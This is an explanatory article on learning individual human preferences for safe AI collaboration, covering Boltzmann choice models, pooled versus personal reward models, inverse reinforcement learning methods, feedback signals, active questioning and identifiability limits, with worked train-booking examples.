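# Learning individual human preferences so that AI can collaborate safely with people

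## What it means to model one person's preferences

Preference learning is the branch of AI research on estimating what people want from evidence such as their choices, ratings, instructions and corrections. An AI system that helps a particular person depends on such an estimate, whether it is a robot arm passing someone a mug or a chatbot drafting a letter. People rarely state everything they care about, and they tend to make mistakes when they try. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, argues that designers can easily misspecify a robot's objective and that the right objective differs from person to person, so a robot should learn its objective from the human it is helping.

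### A traveller and two trains

Suppose an assistant books train journeys for one traveller, and most trips offer her a cheap ticket on a slow train or an expensive one on a fast train. Her *preference* is her ranking of one outcome or action above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective, meaning the ranking is hers, and comparative, meaning it always ranks one thing against another.

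A *reward function* gives each situation or action a number, and here the numbers represent what a person wants. If she prefers the cheap ticket, it gets the higher number. This only works if her preferences are consistent. If she prefers train A to B, B to C and C to A, no three numbers can represent her preferences.

A *policy* is a rule for how likely an agent is to take each action in each situation. The traveller has one (she buys the cheap ticket on most days), and so does the assistant. A *human model* links her reward function to her policy by assuming how a person acts given what they want. Without one, her receipts are not evidence of what she prefers. If she reliably picked whichever train she liked less, the same receipts would point to the opposite preference.

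Researchers most often assume the *Boltzmann choice model*, in which better options are more likely but worse ones still happen:

P(a) = exp(beta × R(a)) / (sum of exp(beta × R(b)) over every available option b)

In the Boltzmann model, the probability P(a) that a person chooses option a is proportional to exp(beta × R(a)), where R(a) is the option's reward. Beta, the *rationality parameter*, sets how reliably she picks the better option. At zero she chooses at random, and as beta goes to infinity she always takes the best option. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) counts this range among the model's practical attractions. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the formula by assuming that the person settles for a good-enough option. The Boltzmann pattern assumes the least else about her choices, among all patterns whose average reward is within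 a fixed margin of the best. A wider margin means a smaller beta.

With only two tickets, dividing top and bottom by exp(beta × R(cheap)) gives

P(cheap) = 1 / (1 + exp(−beta × (R(cheap) − R(fast))))

At beta = 1 this is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. The probability of preferring one option depends only on the difference between the two rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the formula to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

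The assistant can now run the formula backwards. Suppose it starts with two hypotheses and gives each a probability of 0.50. If the traveller cares about price, the cheap ticket has reward 2 and the fast one 1. If she cares about time, the cheap ticket has reward 0 and the fast one 2. She buys the cheap ticket. With beta = 1, a price-minded traveller does that with probability 0.73 and a time-minded one with probability 0.12. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the probability of what she did, then rescales so that the results add up to one:

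(0.50 × 0.73) / (0.50 × 0.73 + 0.50 × 0.12) ≈ 0.86

A second cheap ticket takes the price hypothesis to about 0.97. With a different beta the same purchases count for less.

| | beta = 1 | beta = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of buying cheap if she cares about price | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Chance of buying cheap if she cares about time | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Probability of the price hypothesis after one cheap ticket | 0.86 | 0.70 |
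| Probability of the price hypothesis after two | 0.97 | 0.84 |

The traveller behaves the same way in both columns. If the assistant buys without asking once its confidence reaches 0.90, it starts after two cheap tickets under one value of beta and after three under the other. Its conclusion therefore depends on the human model as well as the data, and we cannot tell from the receipts alone which beta is right.

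Even with a good value of beta, the Boltzmann formula does not accurately describe how people choose. If the timetable gains a second, identical cheap train, the price-minded traveller's chance of going cheap rises from 0.73 to 0.84 at beta = 1, although nothing she cares about has changed. This happens because the formula keeps the relative odds of any two options fixed whatever else is on offer, a property called Luce's axiom. People also make mistakes at a steady rate even when one option is obviously better, which the formula rules out. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that any given answer is random. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) instead varies beta from one comparison to the next, so that answers likely to reflect a bias carry less weight.

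### Her preferences and the average customer's

The booking company could instead fit one reward model to everybody. A *reward model* is a reward function learned from data, usually a neural network, and a *pooled reward model* treats many people's judgments as if they came from one person. Chatbot developers commonly collect comparisons from many raters, fit a pooled reward model to them and train the chatbot to score well on it, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

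Suppose half the company's customers have the price-minded rewards above and half have the time-minded ones. At beta = 1, customers overall buy the cheap ticket 43% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the same figure for a single reward function in which the fast ticket is worth 0.3 more than the cheap one. No customer has that reward function, because the cheap ticket is worth 1 more to half of them and the fast ticket is worth 2 more to the other half.

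Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, describe pooling people's preferences as equivalent to assuming a single user with the population's average preference. In their example, 51% of people prefer one answer to a subjective question and 49% prefer the other. A system that cannot tell users apart can give everyone the majority's answer, so that 49% of them always get the answer they don't prefer, or it can mix the answers, so that this happens to everyone about half the time. The paper also illustrates the gain from telling people apart with a game in which a player picks an option either before or after learning whom it is for. For the train company, booking everyone the fast ticket matches the customer's own choice 57% of the time. Knowing which kind of customer is asking raises that to 81%.

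Pooling also discards how much each person cares. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley-Terry fit to pooled data ranks options by Borda count, which is how often each option wins a comparison, averaged over all its possible rivals. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well-off. Most of them prefer other material to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training leads the chatbot to omit that information. The majority gains slightly, and the students who needed the grant lose a great deal. If four customers in five are well-off, information about the grant wins one comparison in five, no matter how badly the fifth customer needs it.

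A *personal reward model* gives scores that depend on which person the system is serving. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, makes the general case for building such models and points out that someone can be in the minority on formality, detail and tone at once, in which case a pooled model gets all three wrong. Gârbacea adds that one person's preferences shift with context. A traveller who buys cheap tickets for her holidays may want the fastest train to a job interview, so even a personal model needs to account for the situation.

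Personal models have drawbacks, though, and the measured gains can be small. Barreto and colleagues show that when people agree with one another, a model that distinguishes between them may need more data to do equally well. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier, and had each of them talk to four chatbots without knowing which was which. Participants preferred the chatbot tuned to their own past ratings to a generic one, but it was only marginally better than one tuned on everybody's ratings together. Part of the reason may be that people with different tastes ask about different things, so a model tuned on pooled ratings can pick up some of the variation in taste from the questions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether raters have stable preferences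 to personalise to.

### What she wants and what she will do next

An assistant that works alongside someone has to anticipate their actions as well as their aims. After a traveller buys one cheap ticket, the assistant assigns a probability of 0.86 to the hypothesis that she cares more about price than time. The probability that she buys a cheap ticket again is only about 0.65, because the hypothesis may be wrong and because even a traveller who cares more about price sometimes takes the fast train. Some of her behaviour also has little to do with her reward function. If she habitually reaches the station ten minutes late, an assistant that has correctly learned her preference for low fares will still sell her a non-refundable seat on a train she misses.

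Dragan describes an experiment in which 234 online participants worked with a robot avatar to visit a set of locations as quickly as possible. Person and robot had the same objective, so the robot had nothing to learn about what the person wanted. Teams still finished significantly faster when the robot replanned each time the person reached a target than when it stuck to its original joint plan, because people had not followed the optimal plan. Dragan also reports work on handovers, in which people grasp an object in whatever way is comfortable at that moment and then have to twist an arm to put it down. The robot has to anticipate this short-sighted grasp to keep the person comfortable over the whole task.

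A robot can predict a person's actions correctly without knowing their goal. In cooking, several recipes share their opening steps, so a robot could predict every one of those steps and still not know which dish the person is making. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) focuses on this difficulty. The benchmark in *Humans' ALMANAC* (2026) scores language models separately on predicting a collaborator's next move and on inferring the reasoning behind it, because a model might predict the move by fitting surface patterns.

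### What "safe" means

When an assistant relies on a learned model of one person, safe collaboration means that the assistant does not act confidently on a wrong model and that the person can correct it.

In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) studied misplaced confidence in predictions of human movement, using a small drone that flies through a room where someone is walking. The drone predicts her path with the Boltzmann formula, assuming she is heading straight for a known spot. Fisac and colleagues treat beta as a measure of how well that assumption currently explains her movements, rather than how rational she is. The drone assigns a probability to each of about ten values of beta and updates these probabilities at every step she takes. When she swerves around a coffee spill that isn't in the drone's model,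 high values of beta become less probable, the predicted positions spread out, and the drone keeps further away. It accepts only routes with an estimated collision risk below 1%.

That estimate still comes from the model, so it is not an absolute guarantee. Fisac and colleagues also acknowledge that caution can leave the drone barely able to move if the predictions spread widely enough. The train assistant has a milder version of this problem. If it asked before every purchase, it would never buy a wrong ticket, but the traveller would soon go back to booking her own.

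A correction stops a mistake and also gives evidence of what the person prefers. Jeon and colleagues treat switching a robot off as a choice between pressing the button and leaving it alone, so a press is evidence that the person preferred a halted robot to whatever it was about to do. Likewise, if the traveller cancels a booking, the assistant should become less likely to make the same booking next week. Dragan also reports that a robot which treats orders as information about what the person wants has a provable incentive to accept oversight. The proof comes from the theory of assistance games, in which the person and the assistant share a reward function that only the person knows at the start.

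### Where the approach came from

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference purely in terms of choice, without reference to mental states, an idea known as revealed preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists did not go that far, and the view of preferences as mental rankings appears to dominate today. In computer science, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) posed the problem of *inverse reinforcement learning*, inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well on it. According to LessWrong, one motive for the inverse problem was that humans and animals have no visible reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) offered three algorithms,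 but found that a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour, a difficulty that remains. Christiano and colleagues worked on tasks that people can judge but not demonstrate. Contractors compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have tested these models with mathematical proofs, cooperative games and laboratory studies with robots. A proof can show that no amount of a certain kind of data would settle what a person wants, but its assumptions still have to be checked against real people. Cooperative games allow this check because the experimenter sets the goal and can compare the human model with what players do. As *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) points out, if the Boltzmann model cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known, there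 is no hope of inferring the right reward from behaviour alone. In the robot studies, a person reacts to the machine in real time, but the tasks are generally short and simple.

Collections of recorded choices are much larger, and they can be used to test directly whether a personal reward model predicts judgments left out of its training data. An average score on such a test can hide poor predictions for some people. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) reports that models of individual annotators were more accurate for people whose opinions matched other people's, and that more annotations from the same person brought no significant benefit.

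Tests of conversational assistants can follow a whole exchange, but many of them replace the person with a *simulated user*, a program that is often a language model. Kirk and colleagues ran their experiment with real people and with simulated ones. The simulated participants reproduced the overall ranking of the four chatbots, but they matched individual people's judgments far less well than those people matched themselves. A developer choosing between chatbots might accept that mismatch, but it is a serious defect in a test meant to support a claim about one person's preferences.

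Deployed systems show what happens at full scale, over months and with real consequences, but so much changes at once that causes are hard to separate. Experiments can help inform whether an assistant should serve someone's preferences at all, rather than their interests or considered values, but deciding this requires philosophical argument.

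## How preferences are inferred from behaviour and feedback

Buying a ticket is one choice, and the train assistant could interpret it with a single use of Bayes' rule. Longer stretches of behaviour are harder to interpret, because each choice changes which choices come next. A driver who leaves the motorway early might like small roads, or she might be making for the only bridge, and the turn looks the same either way. Researchers describe such sequences with a *Markov decision process*, which has five parts:

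- a set of states, such as the road segments a car can be on
- a set of actions, such as the turns available at the next junction
- transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′
- a discount factor gamma, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less
- a reward function R

The value of a state, V(s), is the total discounted reward the driver can expect from there onwards if she follows a given policy. Q(s, a) is the same total if she takes action a now and follows the policy afterwards:

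Q(s, a) = R(s) + gamma × (sum of T(s, a, s′) × V(s′) over every next state s′)

The best policy takes the action with the highest Q in every state. In inverse reinforcement learning, R is unknown, and the program tries to infer it from the other four parts and a record of what the driver did.

### Ng and Russell's conditions

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell began with the easiest case, a person whose whole policy is known and optimal. For any candidate R, a program can compute the value of every state under her policy. It then checks that her action in each state leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as any other action would reach. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the condition in matrix form:

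(P₁ − Pₐ) (I − gamma × P₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

P₁ contains the transition probabilities for the actions she takes, Pₐ contains those for an alternative, I is the identity matrix, and (I − gamma × P₁)⁻¹ R is the list of state values. The inequality must be true in every state and for every alternative. Because it is linear in R, linear programming can search for solutions quickly.

Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. Suppose a traveller spends every weekend on the coast or in the mountains, chooses freely each time, and always picks the coast. Her choices are optimal under any rewards where R(coast) ≥ R(mountains). Rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy this, as do 1 and 0.99, and even 0 and 0, which would mean she doesn't care where she goes. Ng and Russell therefore added rules of thumb that favour rewards under which the observed action beats the next best by a wide margin, cap the size of rewards,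 and penalise large ones. With a cap of 1 and a light penalty, these rules give the coast 1 and the mountains −1, although her choices don't suggest that she dislikes mountains. With a heavy enough penalty, they give both places zero.

For the more realistic case of a limited set of recorded trips, Ng and Russell wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features and alternated between two steps. The first finds weights under which the person's behaviour earns more reward than every policy generated so far, and the second computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe this algorithm as not very practical or efficient, but an important first step. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains why the field moved on from margin methods. These methods need the demonstration to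 score clearly higher than the alternatives, but real demonstrations are noisy, and the features always miss something the person cared about.

### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the clear winner with a probability for every route. They describe a route by a list of counts f(route), such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. Its reward is θ · f(route), meaning each count times its weight, added up, so learning the driver's preferences means finding the weights θ. Many distributions over routes would reproduce her average counts. Ziebart and colleagues pick the one with the highest entropy, which favours no route beyond what matching the counts requires. When actions have certain outcomes, that distribution is

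P(route) = exp(θ · f(route)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all possible routes. This is the Boltzmann choice model with whole routes as the options and beta absorbed into the weights.

The weights that best explain her trips maximise the likelihood, which is the probability the model gives to the routes she really took. In practice the program maximises its logarithm. The gradient, the direction in which to move the weights, turns out to be simple. Per trip, it is

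(her average counts) − (the average counts the model expects under the current θ)

Suppose a driver has two routes to work that differ only in that one has two turns across oncoming traffic and the other has none. She takes the route without them on eight days out of ten, so she averages 0.4 turns a trip. With a weight of zero on these turns, the model splits her trips evenly between the routes and predicts an average of 1.0. The gradient is the observed average minus the predicted one, or −0.6, so the weight goes down. At a weight of −0.6, the model predicts 0.46 turns, which is still slightly too many. The weight settles at about −0.69, where the two averages match.

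A city has far too many routes to list, so the algorithm never lists them:

1. Working backwards from the destination, it totals exp(reward) over all the ways of finishing the trip from each road segment. The ratios between these totals give the probability of each turn.
2. Working forwards from the start, it uses those probabilities to compute how often the driver should pass along each segment.
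3. It converts these frequencies into expected counts, subtracts them from the observed counts, adjusts the weights and starts again.

When the learned policy's feature counts match the driver's, it gets as much reward as she does under her true weights, whatever those are. This holds only if her reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features. If she takes a longer route to pass her mother's house, and no feature records that, the learned weights will wrongly reflect a preference for the roads on that route.

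Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles of driving on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the rest, giving it each trip's start and destination. On average, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for a baseline that always predicts the fastest route. The model got at least 90% of the route right on 53% of trips, compared with 43% for the baseline. These are real gains, but most of the model's accuracy comes from knowing that drivers like to get there quickly. Ziebart and colleagues suggest that watching a single user would be enough to personalise route recommendations, but the experiment does not show this, because it tested a reward model pooled across all the drivers.

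They also found that applying the Boltzmann formula turn by turn can lead to wrong inferences about preferences. Suppose a driver has three equally good routes, two of which begin with the same turn. If the formula is applied to whole routes, each has a probability of one third. If it is applied to each turn, the route that starts with a different turn has a probability of one half, and the other two have a quarter each. A turn-by-turn system that saw the driver use all three equally often would therefore conclude that she likes that route less than the other two.

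The 2008 formula is only approximate when actions have uncertain outcomes. Rawat and Rust explain that its entropy term also includes the randomness of the world, which biases the model towards risk-seeking behaviour. Ziebart's 2010 revision, maximum causal entropy, includes only the randomness in the person's choices and is the basis of most later versions.

### Keeping several reward functions in play

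Maximum entropy returns one set of weights, and an assistant that has to know when to ask needs to know how sure it should be. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep a probability for every reward function instead:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(R) × (product of exp(beta × Q*(s, a)) / Z(s) over every observed step)

P(R) is the starting probability of R, Q* is Q under the best policy for R, and Z(s) makes the probabilities of the available actions add up to one. The starting probabilities can include background knowledge. For example, if the task has a few goals and little else matters, they can be higher for reward functions that are high in a few states and low elsewhere. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person is trying to maximise her reward rather than exploring, and that her policy doesn't change over time.

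A computer cannot list every reward function, so the algorithm samples them. It starts from a random reward function R and computes the best policy for it. Then it proposes a small change to R. If the new R is more probable given the behaviour, the algorithm always accepts the change. Otherwise, it accepts the change with a probability equal to the new R's probability divided by the old one's. After many steps, the share of steps spent in each region of reward functions roughly matches that region's probability given the behaviour. Recomputing the best policy takes the most time, so the algorithm does it only when the old policy is no longer best.

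Ramachandran and Amir proved that a system that must commit to one policy minimises its expected loss by averaging the possible reward functions, weighted by probability, and acting optimally for that average. In the train example, the average rewards before any purchase are 1.0 for the cheap ticket and 1.5 for the fast one, so the assistant should buy the fast ticket. After one purchase of the cheap ticket, the averages are 1.72 and 1.14, so it should buy the cheap one. The result assumes that no more evidence will arrive, so it leaves out the value of asking her first.

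Ramachandran and Amir also showed that, when the full policy is known and optimal, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a particular starting belief, that most rewards are near zero. Choi and Kim's *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extended this result to most of the earlier algorithms. Rules of thumb for breaking ties between reward functions are therefore assumptions about what people tend to want, and the Bayesian version makes them explicit. In Ramachandran and Amir's tests, their method recovered rewards and policies more accurately than Ng and Russell's, but the tests used simulated agents, not people, in randomly generated problems of 10 to 1,000 states. The sampling is also slow, though *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) greatly reduced the computation each step needs and extended this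 kind of sampling to continuous spaces.

### Mistakes or hidden reasons

Economists who study sequences of choices arrived at almost the same mathematics as inverse reinforcement learning, and Rawat and Rust compare the two traditions. In the economists' model, the person always takes her best option, but her reward includes things that she can see and the observer can't. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning instead treats an unexpected choice as an error. Under standard assumptions, the economists' model gives exactly the same choice probabilities as maximum causal entropy, so an observer can't tell from good predictions alone why the choices vary.

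How an assistant should respond to a choice depends on the explanation for it. If the traveller takes a fast train because she misread the fares, she would probably welcome a warning next time. If she took it because her sister was in hospital, a warning would irritate her, and overriding her choice would do real harm.

### What is still in use

Maximum entropy remains the usual starting point. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Engineers there fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Developers of self-driving cars also use learned rewards to predict and guide driving.

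Copying behaviour directly is often easier than inferring a reward, but copied behaviour fails when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment with a simulated four-legged robot. After the experimenters disabled two of its legs, an imitation method failed completely, while a robot given a separately learned reward found a new way to crawl. The proof behind the reward-learning method assumes that the outcome of every action is certain and that the reward does not depend on which action the agent takes. The second assumption is false for a traveller who minds paying for a ticket, because the reward then depends partly on the act of paying.

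*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) presents a simpler method. An ordinary classifier learns how likely the person is to take each action in each state. The logarithm of that probability is a reward function that reproduces the person's behaviour perfectly, and it is enough for comparing policies in the same environment. It doesn't explain what the person would do under different conditions. To find that out, the analyst must add an assumption from outside the data, such as that doing nothing has a reward of zero in every state, and then use ordinary regression to recover the rest of the reward function. If the assumption is wrong, the recovered reward will be wrong too, and checking its fit to past behaviour won't reveal the error.

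### Comparisons

Watching someone costs her nothing, but she may never face the choice that would settle the matter. The commonest remedy is to show her two options and ask which she prefers. A program then adjusts the reward model to reduce a *loss*, a number that is larger when the model predicts her answers badly. For one comparison it is

loss = −log P(preferred beats rejected) = log(1 + exp(−beta × (R(preferred) − R(rejected))))

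and the program adds this up over all her answers. At beta = 1, a model with the price-minded rewards predicts the cheap ticket with probability 0.73. If she picks it, the loss is 0.31 and the rewards move only slightly further apart. If she picks the fast one, the loss is 1.31, and the push in the opposite direction is nearly three times as strong.

Christiano and colleagues trained a neural network this way in 2017, and the formula is still used. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, from 2026, varies beta between comparisons but keeps the rest of the formula. Personal and pooled reward models can use the same loss.

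Only the difference between the two rewards enters the loss, so adding 100 to every reward doesn't change it. A person can answer a thousand comparisons without revealing whether she would accept any of the options. Comparisons also provide no information about what the two options have in common. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that must cross a room without dirtying a rug. If both paths reach the goal, a person's choice between them may show that she wants the rug kept clean, but not that she wants the robot to reach the goal.

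### Reading other signals as choices

People react to machines in many ways that look nothing like a comparison. They push a robot's arm aside, hit the stop button or say what they want. Jeon and colleagues argue that a system can interpret all of these with the Boltzmann choice model if its designer specifies two things: the set C of options the person was implicitly choosing from, and a *grounding function* ψ that translates each option into robot behaviour. They call this *reward-rational choice*. The probability that she chooses option c is

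P(c) = exp(beta × E[R(ψ(c))]) / (sum of exp(beta × E[R(ψ(c′))]) over every option c′ in C)

E stands for an average, which is necessary when an option corresponds to several possible behaviours.

Now consider one correction. A robot arm is carrying a mug along a path that passes close to a laptop, and the person nudges it away. C is the set of nudges she could have given, including none. A nudge moves only one point on the path, so ψ bends the rest smoothly to meet it while keeping the ends fixed. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose she could only nudge the arm away, nudge it closer or leave it alone. If she wants the laptop kept clear, the resulting paths have rewards 2, −2 and 0. If she just wants a short path, they have rewards −1, −1 and 0, because either nudge adds distance. At beta = 1,

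P(away | clear of laptop) = exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(−2) + exp(0)) ≈ 0.87

P(away | short path) = exp(−1) / (exp(−1) + exp(−1) + exp(0)) ≈ 0.21

If the robot began with a probability of 0.50 for each hypothesis, it now assigns 0.80 to the laptop hypothesis. It can therefore keep clear of the laptop on the next trip too. According to Jeon and colleagues, most earlier work on corrections changed the robot's path but not its reward function. A designer could also treat the nudge as a comparison between the old path and the new one, which would put the probability of the laptop hypothesis at 0.77.

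ψ maps a press of the stop button to the robot's path so far, followed by standing still for the remaining time. Once a robot can learn from several kinds of feedback, the kind a person chooses is also evidence about her preferences. Someone who presses the stop button when she could have nudged the arm probably thought a small correction would not fix the plan.

Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people rewarded and punished a robot according to how it did relative to what they expected. Simply counting a thumbs-up as +1 and a thumbs-down as −1 would ignore those expectations. A rating can instead be treated as a choice between what the robot did and what the person expected it to do, where a thumbs-up picks the first and a thumbs-down picks the second. At beta = 1, a booking worth 1 to the traveller gets a thumbs-up with probability 0.73 if she expected one worth 0, and with probability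 0.27 if she expected one worth 2. An assistant's ratings may therefore fall even as it improves, because its user comes to expect more.

When a person gives a robot a spoken or written instruction, the robot can infer what she wants mostly by comparing her sentence with others she could have used. A robot that never moves would obey "Do not go into the water", but if she had wanted it to stay still, she could have said so, so she probably meant something else. The hard part is working out which behaviours each sentence allows.

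Even the state of a room can count as a choice. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a spotless carpet beside a paved path, which suggests that people have taken care to walk round the carpet.

These inferences all depend on what the designer assumes the person's options were. In a comparison, the options are shown on the screen. When a person nudges a robot or tells it something, the designer has to guess what else the person could have done or said, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inference worse. They add that if a robot's model of the human is bad enough, the robot may learn a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

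### What each signal costs

| Signal | Options the system assumes | Cost to the person | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday behaviour | Everything she could have done | None | Choices she never faces; reasons the system cannot see |
| Demonstration | Every way of doing the task | High; she must be able to do it well | Things she wants but cannot do herself |
| Comparison | The two on show | A quick judgement, many times over | Whatever both options share; whether either is acceptable |
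| Rating | Up or down | One tap | What she had expected |
| Correction | Every nudge, or none | She has to watch and step in | Parts of the task where she let a small fault pass |
| Emergency stop | Press, or do nothing | One press, and the task halts | What was wrong and what to do instead |
| Instruction | Every sentence she might have used | One sentence | Whatever she took for granted |

Since the gaps differ, it makes sense to combine signals. If each signal depends only on the person's reward function and not on the other signals, the system can multiply their probabilities, using a separate beta for each kind. But the signals are not always independent. Someone who has corrected a robot five times may hit the stop button out of exasperation, and multiplying would then count the same complaint six times.

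### Choosing the next question

A system that can ask questions should ask the ones whose answers will tell it most. The standard measure is *expected information gain*, in bits, where one bit is enough to settle which of two equally likely hypotheses is true. For a yes-or-no question,

gain = H(answer) − (average of H(answer | hypothesis) over the hypotheses)

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) is the uncertainty of an answer that is "yes" with probability p. The subtracted term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the system knew what she wanted, because people do not answer perfectly reliably.

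Suppose the train assistant estimates that the traveller is equally likely to care more about price or more about time. It could ask whether she would spend two more hours on a train to save £30, or it could ask whether she likes to book well ahead.

| | Two hours to save £30 | Booking ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of "yes" if price-minded | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Chance of "yes" if time-minded | 0.1 | 0.5 |
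| Overall chance of "yes" | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Uncertainty of the answer | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Uncertainty left if it knew her type | 0.469 | 0.985 |
| Expected gain in bits | 0.53 | 0.01 |

Both questions take her the same few seconds to answer. Either answer to the £30 question raises the probability of one of the hypotheses to 0.90, while a "yes" to the question about booking ahead raises the probability of the price hypothesis only from 0.50 to 0.55.

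A robot can use the same calculation to choose between kinds of feedback, and Jeon and colleagues note that a designer can easily factor in how much of the person's time each kind takes. In the environments they tested, demonstrations were the best feedback to request early, when the robot knew little, and comparisons became better later, for fine-tuning. Two earlier research teams had chosen that order by hand.

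*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to demonstrations, which are hard to collect because each one needs a skilled operator. Its system chooses the conditions for the next demonstration, such as the weight of an object or the friction of a surface. It favours conditions that reveal parts of the reward function that are still uncertain and affect how well the robot will do elsewhere. The system first cycles through all the conditions, because its early estimate of the reward is too poor to guide the choice. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods it was compared with. The main guarantees assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert's level of randomness is known. If the assumed level of randomness is wrong, the guarantees still hold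 with an extra error.

An assistant estimates how much a question will teach it using its own model of the user. If all its hypotheses are about price and time, it calculates an expected gain of zero from asking whether she gets sick facing backwards, so it will never ask. It can also misjudge how reliable her answers are. If the true probabilities for the £30 question are 0.7 and 0.3, the expected gain is 0.12 bits instead of 0.53. After a "yes", the assistant will give the price hypothesis a probability of 0.90 instead of 0.70, and it may stop asking too soon.

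## Mathematical limits on what behaviour reveals

An assistant can correct many of its errors by collecting more data, but some remain however much it collects. These have two main causes. The first is a lack of *identifiability*, which means that the available data could not, even in principle, single out the true reward function. The second is *misspecification*, a mismatch between the system's assumed model of human behaviour and how the person behaves. Most theorems on these problems assume unlimited data, so observing the person for longer would not remove the limits they establish.

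### Different preferences, same behaviour

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions produce the same behaviour when the human model is correct. They did this for three models: a person who always takes the best action, the Boltzmann choice model and maximum causal entropy. In their analysis, a reward can depend on what happens after an action, so taking a train can have one reward if it arrives on time and another if it is late.

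Suppose a fast train is on time nine days in ten and a slow train is never late. Two travellers both get reward 0 from the slow train. One doesn't mind delays and gets reward 1 from the fast train whether or not it is late. The other hates delays and gets reward 2 when the fast train is on time and −8 when it is late, which averages 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−8) = 1. Both travellers therefore choose between the trains in the same way, and an observer can't tell them apart by their choices, however many trips they take.

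Rewards at different times can also cancel out. Say a traveller gets an extra reward of 90 for boarding a train and an extra penalty of 100 for getting off one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, these add up to zero (90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0), so the traveller behaves as they would without them.

Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions give the same Boltzmann behaviour if and only if they differ by some combination of these two changes. The same is true for maximum causal entropy behaviour. The ambiguity is harmless while circumstances stay the same, because neither change affects how the reward function ranks policies. A person who always takes the best action reveals less. If she takes the best of three trains every day, we can't tell from her trips which of the other two she prefers, or whether she likes one of them just as much as the train she takes.

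The ambiguity matters when an assistant uses the learned reward function somewhere new. Suppose engineering works make the fast train late every other day. Its average reward is still 1 for the traveller who doesn't mind delays, but it drops to −3 for the one who hates them. An assistant that had learned the wrong one of these reward functions would now book the wrong train. Skalse and Abate proved that any change in the transition probabilities, however small, can cause such mistakes, and so can almost any change in the discount factor. In the worst case, the learned reward function ranks policies in the opposite order to the true one.

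However, a small change does this much damage only if the reward function is extreme. If the fast train's punctuality slips from 90% to 89%, the delay-hating traveller's average reward only falls from 1 to 0.9. For the fast train to become a bad choice, her reward would have to be something like 101 when it is on time and −899 when it is late. An assistant can guard against this by giving such reward functions a low starting probability, but it can't confirm from her behaviour that this is right.

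### Preferences and mistakes

So far the observer has known how the person's choices depend on her rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn without knowing this. They describe a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of her biases and errors. The observer knows her policy perfectly and has to work out both the reward function and the planner from it.

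At least three pairs fit a traveller who always buys the cheap ticket:

| Explanation | Reward for cheap | Reward for fast | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants the cheap ticket | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher reward |
| She wants the fast ticket and always gets it wrong | 0 | 1 | Takes the option with the lower reward |
| She doesn't care | 0 | 0 | Buys the cheap ticket whatever the rewards are |

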